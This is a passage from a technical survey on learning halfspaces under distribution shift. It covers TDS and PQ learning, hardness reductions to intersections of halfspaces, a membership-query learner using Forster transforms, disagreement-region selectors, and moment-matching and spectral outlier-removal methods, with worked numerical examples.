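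A shorter argument proves this consequence without the grid of tests, gives a better constant, and makes it clearer why TDS learning is hard here. Let D be any distribution of points labelled by an intersection of k halfspaces, with half of its weight inside the intersection and half outside. (As with DNF formulas, an uneven split is the easy case.) Let P be the distribution of the inside points and Q that of the outside points. For each of the k inequalities that define the intersection, let gᵢ be the halfspace that gives label 1 to the points violating inequality i. Every gᵢ gives label 0 to all of P, so if we label every training point 0, any of the k functions could be the true rule. Every point in Q violates some inequality, so at least one gᵢ gives label 1 to a fraction 1/k or more of Q.

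Now run the TDS learner on these training data, with an even mixture of P and Q as the test distribution.

- Suppose it nearly always accepts. Measured against this gᵢ, its hypothesis h has error at most ε on the mixture, and therefore at most 2ε on P and at most 2ε on Q. So h gives label 1 to at most 2ε of P but to at least 1/k − 2ε of Q.
- Suppose it rejects at least 2% of the time. The hybrid argument then produces a test that accepts single points from P slightly more often than single points from Q.

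In both cases, if ε < 1/(4k), we get a function that distinguishes points inside the intersection from points outside it slightly better than chance. Since D was arbitrary, ordinary boosting turns these weak functions into an accurate classifier for the intersection. The acceptances that prevented ordinary boosting in the general reduction are not a problem here, because the labels separate P from Q.

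For two halfspaces and ε = 5%, an accepted h labels at most 10% of the inside points and at least 40% of the outside points as 1. Predicting "outside" where h is 1 and "inside" elsewhere is therefore correct on at least 65% of D. Any fixed ε below 12.5% keeps this accuracy above 50%. So a TDS learner for halfspaces with only 90% accuracy, but with running time polynomial in the dimension for every P, would give a polynomial-time algorithm for learning intersections of two halfspaces to any accuracy.

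The implication goes one way. A fast algorithm for intersections would remove this obstacle, but it would not supply a TDS learner.

### What is proved and what is assumed

The reduction is proven, but how much it implies about TDS learning depends on how hard it is to learn intersections of k halfspaces, and the evidence for that hardness varies a lot with k. Here d is the input dimension.

Whether intersections of two halfspaces can be learned in polynomial time under arbitrary distributions is an open problem, and Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues still listed it as unsolved in *Beyond Multi-Index Models* in November 2026. In March, Alman and colleagues gave the first algorithm whose running time is less than exponential in d. It learns any function of k halfspaces in time 2^(√d · (log d)^O(k)). Tiegel (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, wrote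 that there was no evidence of hardness for two halfspaces apart from some structural results. One of these, due to Sherstov, is that some intersections of two halfspaces over bit strings are not the sign of any polynomial of degree much below d. This rules out the standard technique of fitting a low-degree polynomial, but not every algorithm. It is also NP-hard to learn the intersection of two halfspaces if the output has to be an intersection of a fixed number of halfspaces, but TDS learners may output any hypothesis, so that result doesn't apply to them. A polynomial-time TDS learner for a constant ε such as 5% may therefore still exist, and finding one would settle an old open question.

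For larger k there are conditional lower bounds. Klivans and Sherstov showed in 2009 that polynomially many halfspaces are hard to learn if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in high dimensions) are hard. Cryptographers already rely on this hardness. Tiegel reduced the number of halfspaces to anything that grows faster than log log d, under the stronger assumption that even quantum computers need exponential time for the lattice problems. Under that assumption, using his result in the argument above with k = log d and ε = 1/(5 log d) rules out a TDS learner for halfspaces that works for every P in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

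Tiegel proved unconditionally that a statistical query algorithm needs averages with a precision of d^(−Ω(k)), or exponentially many queries, to do even slightly better than guessing on intersections of k halfspaces. The bound carries over to TDS learners that use only statistical queries. Suppose such a learner queries the average of some function over the test data. If that average differs noticeably between P and the mixture, the function is itself a weak distinguisher. If none of the queried averages differ noticeably, the learner gets the same answers as it would for Q = P, so it must accept, and its h is again a weak classifier for the intersection. A distribution-free TDS learner of this kind for halfspaces therefore needs a precision of d^(−Ω(1/ε)) or exponentially many queries.

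### Why a margin does not help

The *margin* of a point x with respect to a halfspace sign(w·x) is |w·x|/(‖w‖‖x‖), which measures how far the direction of x is from the boundary. Large margins often make learning easier. If every point has margin at least γ, the Perceptron, a simple algorithm that corrects its weights after each mistake, learns a halfspace in time about d/(γ²ε), a known bound stated in *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* (2025). This raises the question of whether the hard cases for TDS learning all involve points extremely close to the boundary.

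They don't, because conjunctions are halfspaces with a margin. The conjunction of the bits in a set S is 1 exactly when the sum of those bits exceeds |S| − ½. The sum is a whole number, so it always differs from |S| − ½ by at least ½. To write the rule as a homogeneous halfspace, append a constant 1 to the input, with weight −(|S| − ½). The weight vector then has length √(|S|² + ¼), and an input of b bits has length at most √(b + 1). Every bit string therefore has margin at least

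½ / [√(b² + ¼) · √(b + 1)] ≈ 1/(2b^1.5).

For 100 bits this is about 0.0005. That is small, but it shrinks only polynomially with b, so the Perceptron's running time stays polynomial.

Suppose a TDS learner for halfspaces worked for every P with a margin, in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/γ. It would then be a TDS learner for conjunctions under every distribution over bit strings. Restricting P to a region keeps the margin, so the equivalence theorem still applies and gives a PQ learner for conjunctions. Kalai and Kanade showed that such a learner would lead to efficient PAC learning of DNF formulas. The shorter argument also works here, with the terms of the formula in place of the gᵢ. For a formula with 20 terms, any ε below 1.25% is enough.

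Statistical query algorithms also need superpolynomial time when the halfspaces have an inverse-polynomial margin. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) cites a lower bound of about 2^√d on the time these algorithms need to learn intersections of √d halfspaces over bit strings, even if all the weights are integers of polynomial size. Halfspaces with such weights have an inverse-polynomial margin under every distribution. These results don't rule out a fast TDS learner when the margin stays fixed, say at 0.1, as the dimension grows.

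### Asking for labels

One way around the hardness is to restrict P, for example to a Gaussian. Klivans and colleagues instead keep P arbitrary but let the learner ask for labels through membership queries, only during training and before it receives the unlabelled test data. They prove that halfspaces are then PQ learnable in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Counting the PQ learner's abstentions gives a TDS learner as well.

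The hardness argument fails here because whoever runs the reduction would have to answer the learner's questions without knowing the functions gᵢ, any of which could be the true rule. With a few labels from outside the intersection, the learner could identify which gᵢ is the true rule.

This works only if the learner can query points outside the support of P. The equivalence paper's introduction describes queries "in the support of the training distribution", but its formal definition allows any point in the input space, and its algorithm relies on this. If the learner could query only points in the support of P, the answer in the hard example would always be 0, so the reduction could supply it and the problem would remain hard.

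The algorithm has three parts. We assume the halfspace is homogeneous, so f(x) = sign(w·x) with w of length 1, and the labels are +1 and −1.

To estimate the halfspace's unit normal vector w, the learner draws points x from a Gaussian with variance π/2 in each coordinate, queries each label f(x), and averages f(x)·x. In directions perpendicular to w, positive and negative values cancel on average. Along w, multiplying by the label makes every value positive, and the average is √(2/π)·√(π/2) = 1. The expected value of f(x)·x is therefore exactly w. With (2000d/γ²)·ln(d/δ) queries, the estimate ŵ is within γ/3 of w with probability at least 1 − δ.

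For a point x of length 1, ŵ·x and w·x then differ by at most γ/3. The selector accepts x if |ŵ·x| ≥ 2γ/3, and the classifier predicts sign(ŵ·x). On an accepted point, w·x has the same sign as ŵ·x, so the prediction is correct. The selector also accepts every point with a margin of at least γ. Both guarantees hold for all points on the unit sphere at once, whatever Q is.

**Creating a margin.** P may put all its weight very close to the boundary, in which case the selector would reject everything. Estimating w more precisely doesn't solve this in general, because for any fixed precision P could put its weight even closer to the boundary. The learner instead changes coordinates with a *Forster transform*, an invertible matrix A chosen so that the points y = Ax/‖Ax‖ are spread almost evenly over all directions. Specifically, the average of yyᵀ over the training points should be close to the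 identity matrix divided by d. Then for every unit vector v, the average of (v·y)² is at least 1/(2d). Since (v·y)² never exceeds 1, the reverse Markov inequality shows that at least a fraction 1/(4d) of the points have (v·y)² ≥ 1/(4d), and therefore a margin of at least 1/(2√d).

The transform does not affect the labels. If w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw, then w′·Ax = w·x, so a halfspace in the old coordinates is still a halfspace in the new ones. To get the label of a point y in the new coordinates, the learner queries f at A⁻¹y.

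Sometimes no suitable A exists, because too many points lie in a subspace of lower dimension. An algorithm by Diakonikolas, Tzamos and Kane finds either A or such a subspace in polynomial time. If it finds a subspace, the learner continues inside it. If the subspace has dimension r, it contains more than a fraction r/d of the points, and at least 1/(4r) of those get a margin. So at least 1/(4d) of all the points again get a margin.

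Each round labels at least a fraction 1/(4d) of the remaining training points. The learner sets these aside, computes a new transform for the rest and repeats. After 4d·ln(2/ε) rounds, at most a fraction ε/2 of the training points remain. The selector runs each test point through the same rounds in order, gives it the label from the first round that accepts it, and rejects it if none does. With a training set of order d³/ε², up to logarithmic factors, the selector rejects a point drawn from P with probability at most ε.

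For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this means at most 212 rounds. With δ = 0.05, the stated constants give about 10 million queries per round, or 2 billion in total. The constant 2000 is generous, but a human could not answer this many queries at any plausible setting. The queried points are also random Gaussian points, which in many applications would mean nothing to a human labeller.

### One round in two dimensions

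Suppose P puts half its weight on a = (1, 0.01) and half on b = (1, −0.01), and let w = (−0.009, 1). The boundary is a line through the origin with slope 0.009, so a has label +1 and b has label −1. The margins are about 0.001 for a and 0.019 for b, both far below the algorithm's target margin in two dimensions, γ = 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.354. Estimating w well enough to label a directly would take about 125,000 times as many queries as a round with γ = 0.354.

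The Forster transform multiplies the second coordinate by 100. The points become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular and, once scaled to length 1, perfectly spread out. The boundary now has slope 0.9, with unit normal (−0.669, 0.743), so b has margin 0.999, while a has only 0.053.

The learner draws Gaussian points (y₁, y₂), asks for the labels of (y₁, y₂/100), and estimates the normal vector with an error of at most 0.118. It accepts a point if the estimated margin is at least 0.236. It therefore accepts b, whose estimated margin is at least 0.881, and labels it correctly. It does not yet accept a, whose estimated margin is at most 0.171.

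In the next round, only a is left. It lies on a line through the origin, so the learner continues inside this one-dimensional subspace, where a has margin 1. Queries along the line show which half is positive, and the learner accepts a.

If the estimates were exact, the final selector would abstain only on points whose slope lies between about 0.005 and 0.015, except those on the line through a. It would accept a test point such as (0, 1) and label it correctly, although P has no weight near it.

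### Why earlier lower bounds for queries still stand

The learner never uses the test data, and except with probability δ, every label it gives is correct. This is more than PQ learning requires, and it meets the definition of *reliable and probably useful* learning, which is a different model from the reliable learning of Kalai and Kanade. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett had proved that learning halfspaces in this model takes exponentially many membership queries. Klivans and colleagues point out that the lower bound applies only to queries inside a ball of bounded radius, while their own learner can query anywhere.

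Suppose P is uniform on a ball and every label and query answer inside the ball has been 0. The true halfspace may miss the ball entirely or cut off a small cap that contains none of the points labelled so far. Any point outside the convex hull of the labelled points could lie in such a cap, so the learner can be certain only of labels inside the hull. By a theorem of Elekes, the convex hull of N points in a d-dimensional ball fills at most a fraction N/2^d of the ball's volume. With 100 dimensions and a billion labelled points, that fraction is less than 10⁻²⁰, so a learner that makes no errors has to reject almost every point in the ball.

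The difficulty disappears if the learner can query points outside the ball. When x is very far from the origin, the offset θ in a halfspace sign(w·x − θ) hardly matters, so the label is nearly always sign(w·x). The learner can therefore find w from distant queries even if the boundary never touches the ball.

The algorithm uses the same fact to handle halfspaces with an offset. It appends a constant 1 to each input, which makes the halfspace homogeneous in d + 1 dimensions. To label a point (x, c) in the larger space, it queries f at x/c and multiplies the answer by the sign of c. When c is close to 0, the query point is very far from the origin. The query is undefined at c = 0, but this occurs with probability zero.

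### Queries in testable agnostic learning

Queries help here, although a result from a few months earlier in a related model gave little reason to expect this. In that model, *testable agnostic learning*, there is no distribution shift, and the labels may be arbitrary. The learner either rejects its data or outputs a hypothesis whose error is within ε of the best in the class, and it must accept if the inputs follow a specified distribution, such as the uniform one. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, proved that if a learner with queries can do this in time t, then ordinary agnostic learning under the same distribution is possible from random examples alone in time polynomial in t.

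Their proof uses random answers to the learner's queries. Suppose we have labelled examples with uniformly distributed inputs, and want to know whether the labels follow some function g in the class or are coin tosses. For simplicity, assume every function in the class gives each label to half of the inputs. We choose a random function r, answer every query according to r, and keep only the examples whose label agrees with r.

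If the labels are coin tosses, the inputs we keep are still uniform. The learner must then accept, and its error on fresh examples will be close to 50%. If the labels follow g, the inputs we keep are those where g and r agree, so g fits all of them. The learner either rejects, because these inputs are no longer uniform, or finds a hypothesis with low error. We can therefore tell the two cases apart from the learner's behaviour, although nobody answered a real query. Kothari and Livni showed earlier that an algorithm that can do this can be turned into an agnostic learner.

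The same trick does not work on the halfspace learner. Its guarantee applies only when one halfspace produced all the labels, including the answers to its queries, and random answers fit no halfspace.

The two results differ in how they treat noise as well as in distribution shift, and noise may explain most of the contrast that Klivans and colleagues describe as a clear separation between testable learning and TDS learning. Even without shift or any option to reject, queries make some noiseless learning problems easier under standard cryptographic assumptions, while Feldman showed in 2009 that they do not help agnostic learning under arbitrary distributions. Neither new result covers TDS learning with both queries and arbitrary labels.

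Testable learning can be harder than agnostic learning. For monotone functions over d bits, where changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never lowers the output, testable learning from random examples takes a number of examples exponential in d, while agnostic learning takes only about 2^√d. Lange and Qiao's theorem doesn't rule out a testable learner that closes this gap by using queries, but they conjecture that none exists.

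## Which whole-set tests for halfspaces already show which points to reject?

The grid of tests can't turn a TDS learner that works only for Gaussian data into a PQ learner, but for many halfspaces the grid isn't needed. Klivans and colleagues' TDS learner for homogeneous halfspaces checks test points one at a time and counts how many fail, so a PQ learner can abstain on the points that fail.

From here on, P is the standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and a single halfspace labels all the data correctly unless stated otherwise.

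### The disagreement region

Suppose ERM returns a hypothesis f̂ after seeing enough training data to guarantee that f̂ and the true function f differ on at most a fraction ε′ of P. Every function in the class that is this close to f̂ is then a candidate for f. The *disagreement region* is the set of points that at least two candidates label differently. Both f and f̂ are candidates, so f̂ is correct outside this region.

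In the four-point example, the region for ε′ = 0 contains ±v but not ±u, so it has probability 0 under P and 1/2 under Q. For thresholds on a line, with P uniform on [0, 1] and an estimated threshold of 0.4, the candidates have thresholds within ε′ of 0.4, and the region is an interval of width 2ε′.

The idea comes from active learning, where the learner chooses which points to have labelled and saves effort by asking only about points in the region. Researchers in that field measure the region's size with the *disagreement coefficient*

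θ(ε′) = sup P(region of radius r around f) / r,

where the supremum is over all f in the class and all r ≥ ε′. In the threshold example, the ratio is 2. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) also measures the region under Q. If Q is uniform on an interval twice as long with the threshold at its centre, the ratio falls to 1, because Q puts less weight near the threshold.

Klivans and colleagues turn this into a general TDS learner. It runs ERM with an accuracy ε′ for which ε′·θ(ε′) ≤ ε/2, then rejects the test set if too many of its points lie in the region. The method works for any class with a small enough coefficient, if ERM is feasible and the learner can check whether a point lies in the region.

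### The TDS learner for homogeneous halfspaces

Two homogeneous halfspaces whose normal vectors form an angle α disagree on exactly a fraction α/π of a Gaussian, so the learner can work with angles:

1. Use linear programming to find a halfspace that fits all the training labels. Call its unit normal vector ŵ. With enough data, the true normal w is within an angle α of ŵ.
2. For each test point x, check whether some unit vector within an angle α of ŵ gives x a different label than ŵ does.
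3. If more than 3ε/4 of the test points fail this check, reject the test set. Otherwise accept, and label every point sign(ŵ·x).

In the original version, step 2 finds the largest and smallest values of w′·x over all candidates w′ and compares their signs. There is also a closed formula. Tilting the hyperplane by α can carry it past x only if the direction of x is within α of the hyperplane, so the region consists of the points with

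|ŵ·x| ≤ sin(α)·‖x‖.

It is a thin wedge on each side of the estimated hyperplane, and it widens with distance from the origin.

The test is sound because ŵ can be wrong only inside the region, so ŵ makes few errors when few test points fall there. Completeness requires the region's weight under P to be at most about ε/2, which the learner achieves by making α small.

Klivans and colleagues require on the order of d/ε + 1/ε² test points, up to logarithms. The d/ε term is unnecessary, because the region depends only on the training data and the learner has to estimate only one probability, the region's weight under Q. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 300,000 test points are enough for ε = 1% and δ = 5%, for any d.

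### The same region as a selector

Goel and colleagues observe that this method already contains a PQ learner. The classifier predicts sign(ŵ·x) outside the region and abstains inside it. If w is within α of ŵ, every prediction is correct, so the error is zero on every Q. The rejection rate is the Gaussian weight of the region.

The selector depends only on ŵ and α, so the learner can build it before any test data exist and reuse it for every later test distribution. Counting its abstentions on a test set recovers the TDS learner. For this class, converting in either direction requires no more than estimating one probability.

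The learner with membership queries also abstains near an estimated hyperplane, but a Gaussian P makes its queries and changes of coordinates unnecessary.

How much of Q the selector rejects depends on the directions of the test points, not their lengths. For example, if Q is a Gaussian with twice the standard deviation of P, the selector rejects exactly the same share of Q as of P. In 100 dimensions these two distributions barely overlap, so the general bound based on total variation distance allows the selector to reject everything. If Q instead puts all its weight very close to the hyperplane, the selector does reject all of it.

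### A calculation in 100 dimensions

Let d = 100, and suppose the learner has found the normal vector to within α = 0.001 radians. We want a rejection rate of at most 1%.

The direction of a Gaussian point is uniform on the sphere, so t = ŵ·x/‖x‖ is distributed like one coordinate of a random unit vector. Its density is c·(1 − t²)^((d−3)/2), which *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) uses to bound the weight of bands around t = 0. The density is highest at t = 0, where it equals c, about 3.96 for d = 100. The region is the band |t| ≤ 0.001, so its weight is about 0.002 × 3.96 = 0.79%, and the selector meets the target.

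For any d ≥ 3, the same calculation gives

rej(P) ≤ α·√(2(d − 1)/π) ≈ 0.8·α·√d.

A TDS learner with ε = 1% would need a slightly better estimate, with α ≤ 0.00063, because its region may have a weight of at most 0.5%.

A single candidate at an angle of 0.001 from ŵ disagrees with it on only 0.032% of P. The region is about 25 times as large because different candidates disagree with ŵ on different points. This ratio is the disagreement coefficient, here about 2.5·√d, which is within the range of (π/4)·√d to π·√d given in *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011).

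The table shows how the number of labels needed for a 1% rejection rate grows with the dimension d. Each count is d divided by the allowed error, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column gives the same count for an ordinary PAC learner with an error of 1%.

| Dimension | Largest angle | Allowed error on P | Labels, roughly | Labels for PAC learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24° | 0.13% | 7,500 | 1,000 |
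| 100 | 0.072° | 0.040% | 250,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.023° | 0.013% | 8 million | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0072° | 0.0040% | 250 million | 1 million |

Klivans and colleagues choose a much smaller accuracy, ε^(3/2)/(10√d), which is 0.00001 for d = 100 and ε = 1%. Their proof loosely bounds the length of x with Markov's inequality. Working with directions alone avoids this loose bound and reduces the number of labels from order (d/ε)^(3/2) to order d^(3/2)/ε, up to logarithms.

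The method requires that low error on P imply a small angle and that P have little weight near any hyperplane through the origin. P doesn't have to be exactly Gaussian. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* proves that the coefficient is still of order √d for elliptically symmetric distributions with a finite, nonsingular covariance and no point mass at the centre, once we shift the centre to the origin. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) gives a bound of order √d·log(1/ε) for log-concave distributions with mean zero and identity covariance, which include suitably scaled uniform distributions on convex bodies.

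### Halfspaces of moderate bias

Now let the hyperplane lie at distance |τ| from the origin, so that f(x) = sign(w·x − τ). A larger |τ| makes the halfspace more biased towards one label.

To estimate w, Klivans and colleagues average y·x over the training examples, where y is the label, and scale the result to length 1. To estimate τ, they try the value of ŵ·x for each training point x and keep the one that gives the fewest training errors. The average of y·x points in the direction of w, but its expected length is only

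√(2/π)·e^(−τ²/2).

The random error in the other d − 1 directions doesn't shrink with τ, so the learner needs roughly (π/2)·(d − 1)·e^(τ²)/α² examples to get the angle down to α. Goel and colleagues' general bound for recovering both parameters is e^(O(τ²))·log(1/δ) times a polynomial in d and the inverse accuracy.

| Distance τ | Share of the rarer label | Factor e^(τ²) | Examples for d = 100, α = 0.001 |
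|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| 1 | 16% | 2.7 | 4.2 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 2.3% | 55 | 8.5 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | 0.13% | 8,100 | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.9 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |

Even at τ = 0, averaging needs far more examples than linear programming. Averaging only the points with the rarer label would reduce the factor to order e^(τ²/2). But no method can avoid exponential growth in τ², because the labels give almost no information about the direction until the rarer one appears.

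Once the learner has estimated w and τ to within β, it proceeds as before. The region contains every point on which some two halfspaces within these tolerances disagree, and the learner can check membership with a small convex program. The TDS learner counts the test points in the region, and the PQ learner abstains on them. With d = 100 and β = 0.001, the region has Gaussian weight of about 0.9% at τ = 0 and 0.12% at τ = 2. The weight falls as τ grows because the hyperplane moves to where the Gaussian density is lower.

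Both learners run in polynomial time if the rarer label has probability at least some fixed power of ε. Then |τ| is at most of order √(log(1/ε)), so e^(O(τ²)) is polynomial in 1/ε.

### A halfspace at distance √d

The method fails when the bias is large. Klivans and colleagues give the example of a halfspace at distance √d from the origin in an unknown direction. In 100 dimensions the distance is 10, and a Gaussian point lies beyond the hyperplane with probability 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Every training label is therefore −1, and halfspaces at distance 10 in all other directions fit the data equally well.

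Any point x with ‖x‖ > 10 is in the disagreement region, because the halfspace at distance 10 in the direction of x labels it +1 and the one in the opposite direction labels it −1. About 48% of points drawn from the Gaussian have length above 10. A selector that abstains on the region would therefore reject nearly half of P, and a TDS learner that counts points in the region would reject the test set even when Q = P. More data would not help until the learner had about 10²³ examples.

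The hypothesis that labels everything −1 is almost perfect on P, but Q may put all its weight beyond the unknown hyperplane. To rule this out, Klivans and colleagues compare the test set's moments (averages of products of coordinates, such as x₁² or x₁x₂³) with those of a Gaussian. If all moments up to an even degree k match, the average of (w·x)^k is close to its Gaussian value for every unit vector w, including the unknown one. By Markov's inequality, the share of test points beyond the hyperplane is then at most about that Gaussian value divided by τ^k. For τ = 4, the bound is 6.25% with k = 2 and 0.16% with k = 8.

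A degree of order log(1/ε) is enough, so the algorithm takes time d^(O(log 1/ε)). Klivans and colleagues, in their paper on intersections of halfspaces, prove a lower bound showing that the difficulty extends beyond this method. When all the training labels agree, a TDS learner has to detect whether Q puts noticeable weight beyond a distant hyperplane in an unknown direction. For ε = d⁻⁴, a statistical query algorithm with a comparable number of training examples needs either a precision of d^(−Ω(log(1/ε)/log log(1/ε))) or exponentially many queries to the test distribution. Such algorithms therefore cannot run in polynomial time unless both labels are reasonably common.

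### Why a failed moment test doesn't identify bad points

A test that counts points in a region converts to PQ learning without loss if the hypothesis is correct outside that region. A moment test doesn't identify a region to reject, because a moment mismatch is a property of the whole sample.

Suppose Q is a Gaussian with half the standard deviation of P. The variance in every direction is 1/4 instead of 1, so the moment test rejects the test set. Yet the test points are even less likely than training points to lie beyond a distant hyperplane, so labelling them all −1 would be safe. Deleting points until the test passes would be a poor way to build a selector, because raising the variance to 1 in just one direction would mean deleting at least 87% of the test points, starting with those closest to the origin in that direction. Goel and colleagues note more generally that it is unclear how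 to prune a dataset efficiently until its moments match, and that doing so may remove a constant fraction of the ordinary points.

Tests of averages can still be better for TDS learning, even with homogeneous halfspaces. If labels are noisy, the learner may be unable to make the angle much smaller than λ, the lowest combined error of any halfspace on P and Q. Suppose the remaining candidates each disagree with ŵ on up to 1% of P. In 100 dimensions, the region where at least one of them disagrees covers about a quarter of P, so counting test points in it is useless. But a TDS learner only needs each candidate, taken separately, to disagree with ŵ on few test points, because only one candidate is the best halfspace. Klivans and colleagues certify this with a test based on low-degree moments, which gives an error of O(λ) + ε with no factor of √d. The test doesn't provide a selector, since the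 candidates may disagree with ŵ on different points.

PQ learning with noisy labels needs other methods. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives the sharpest known error bounds for halfspaces under a Gaussian P. For noiseless halfspaces with a large bias, Goel and colleagues replace moment matching with a weaker condition that an algorithm can restore by removing outliers.

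## What replaces a test of averages when single points must be rejected?

Klivans and colleagues use moment tests as a general method for TDS learning that covers intersections of halfspaces, decision trees and small formulas, as well as halfspaces with a large bias. A PQ learner for these classes needs a different condition on the test data that it can enforce by rejecting single points. Goel and colleagues found such a condition in 2024, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues found another in 2026 that works for more classes.

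### How moment matching works

The method has one parameter, a degree k:

1. Estimate all moments of the test set up to degree 2k. Reject the test set if any of them differs noticeably from the same moment of P.
2. Otherwise accept. Fit a polynomial q of degree k to the training labels by least squares, and label each test point with the sign of q(x).

A polynomial of degree k in d variables has at most about d^k coefficients, so this takes time d^(O(k)).

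It works for classes with *L2-sandwiching polynomials* of low degree. With labels +1 and −1, a function f has such polynomials with precision σ if there are two polynomials p_down and p_up, of degree at most k, such that

- p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x, and
- the average of (p_up − p_down)² under P is at most σ.

The learner doesn't need to know the two polynomials. They only have to exist.

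A halfspace with a large bias is an easy example. Let f be +1 where w·x > τ and −1 elsewhere, with P Gaussian. For even k, we can take p_down = −1 and p_up = −1 + 2(w·x/τ)^k. Then p_up is never below −1, and it exceeds 1 wherever w·x > τ. For τ = 4 and k = 4, the average squared gap between the two polynomials is 4 · 105/4⁸, or 0.64%.

The inequalities must hold at every x because Q's mass may lie anywhere. A polynomial that approximates f well on average under P can be far from f in a region where P has almost no mass.

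The proof relies on a *transfer lemma*: if the moments match, the average squared distance between two low-degree polynomials is nearly the same on the test set as under P. Suppose the labels are noiseless. Where the sign of q(x) is wrong, q(x) and f(x) differ by at least 1, so the error on the test set is at most the average of (q − f)². This is not a polynomial, but since f lies between p_down and p_up,

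(q − f)² ≤ 2(q − p_down)² + 2(p_up − p_down)².

The right-hand side is a polynomial of degree at most 2k. Its average over the test set is a weighted sum of moments that the learner has checked, so it is close to its average under P. Under P, the second squared gap averages at most σ by definition. The first averages at most 4σ, apart from sampling error, because least squares fits the training labels at least as well as p_down does, so q and p_down are each within an average squared distance σ of f. The total is therefore at most 2 · 4σ + 2σ = 10σ, apart from sampling error.

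Noisy labels add a term of order λ. The argument depends on squared distances because the absolute difference between two polynomials is not a polynomial, so moments don't determine its average.

### From matching moments to bounding squares

In the earlier example of a Gaussian that is too narrow, the moment test fails because the test set lacks points far from the origin, and a selector cannot add any. An average of x₁² that is too high is easier to correct, because removing points with a large x₁² lowers it.

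A moment such as x₁x₂x₃ averages products that can be positive or negative, so even an excess may come from either too many positive products or too few negative ones.

A few points far from the origin can also change a high moment a lot. According to Goel and colleagues, a total variation distance of only ε/d^(O(k)) can therefore be enough to cause a rejection.

However, the proof above works even if the moments don't match, as long as the average squares of certain polynomials are not much larger on the test points than under P. Squares are never negative, so any excess comes from points where the square is large. Goel and colleagues therefore require that, for some factor C and every polynomial p of degree at most k, the average of p² over the test points, with rejected points counted as zero, is at most C times its average under P. They call this condition *spectral boundedness*. The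 error on accepted points is then at most 10Cσ.

### Spectral outlier removal

The algorithm of Goel and colleagues enforces the condition by repeatedly looking for the polynomial that violates it most. Its inputs are samples from P and Q, a degree k, an allowance ε and a parameter α between 0 and 1. We scale every polynomial so that the average of its square under P is 1.

1. Reject every point at which some scaled polynomial has a square above B = 4d^(3k)/ε. Such points are rare under P.
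2. Among the remaining test points, find the scaled polynomial p with the largest average square. If this average is at most about 50/α, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest threshold t for which points with p(x)² > t are at least 10/α times as common among the remaining test points as in the sample from P, with a small allowance for sampling error. Reject all points with p(x)² > t and return to step 2.

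Step 2 is an eigenvalue problem. One matrix determines the average square of every polynomial, and each of its entries is the average of the product of two monomials. After scaling, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the polynomial we want, which is why the method is called spectral.

A suitable threshold always exists in step 3. The average of p² equals the integral, over t from 0 to B, of the share of points with p(x)² > t. If that share were less than 10/α times its value under P for every t, the average over the test points would be less than about 10/α times the average under P, but the average over the test points is above 50/α.

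The final selector g rejects a point if step 1 or any round of step 3 would reject it. With probability at least 1 − δ, it has two properties:

- For every polynomial p of degree at most k, the average of p(x)²·g(x) under Q is at most 200/α times the average of p(x)² under P.
- The rejection rate satisfies rej(P) ≤ α·TV(P, Q) + ε/2.

The first follows from the stopping rule. For the second, each round removes at least 10/α times as much of the test sample as of P. Summing over the rounds gives rej(P) ≤ (α/10)·rej(Q), plus a small term for step 1 and sampling errors. Since rej(Q) is at most rej(P) + TV(P, Q), rearranging gives a bound of the stated form. A smaller α tightens the bound on rej(P) but allows larger squares on the accepted points.

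Each round removes at least one test point, so the loop must end. But the selector contains one rule per round and, as with Rejectron, its guarantees extend to fresh points only if it has few rules. The number of rounds therefore must not grow with the sample size.

Goel and colleagues get a better bound by tracking the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues after scaling. There are at most about d^k eigenvalues, so the largest is at least 1/d^k of the sum. Each round lowers the average square of its polynomial from above 50/α to about 22/α, a drop of more than half, and so removes at least about 1/(2d^k) of the sum. The sum starts at no more than B·d^k and is above 1 whenever another round is needed, so there are at most on the order of k·d^k·log(Bd) rounds, regardless of sample size.

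In 2018, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart used a similar method of removing outliers to learn from partly corrupted training data. They assumed that outliers were a limited fraction of the data, which a PQ learner can't assume because all of Q may be out of distribution. Their bound on the average squares also grew with the degree, while the eigenvalue argument gives a bound that doesn't depend on the degree.

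### A one-dimensional example

Let P be the standard Gaussian on a line. Let Q draw a point from P with probability 99% and return the point 100 otherwise. We use k = 1, α = 1 and ε = 0.0001, and treat sample averages as exact.

The polynomials are a + bx, and their average square under P is a² + b². When a² + b² = 1, the square at x = 100 is at most 10,001. This is below the cut-off B = 40,000, so step 1 leaves the far-off points in place. In step 2, the polynomial with the largest average square under Q is almost exactly p(x) = x, and its average square is about 101, above the limit of 50.

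Step 3 finds the smallest distance from the origin beyond which Q has ten times as much weight as P. If G is the Gaussian weight beyond that distance, then 0.01 + 0.99G = 10G, so G = 0.11% and the distance is about 3.26. The algorithm rejects every point beyond it. No polynomial then has an average square much above 1, and the algorithm stops. The selector removed all the points at 100 and rejected 0.11% of P, below the guaranteed maximum of 1.005%.

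If the unusual points were at 5 instead of 100, the average of x² under Q would be 1.24. A precise moment test would reject the test set, but outlier removal would keep every point.

With α = 0.1, the limit in step 2 is 500, so for k = 1 the algorithm keeps even the points at 100. With degree 2, step 1 removes these points immediately, because the square of (x² − 1)/√2 at x = 100 is about 50 million, far above B.

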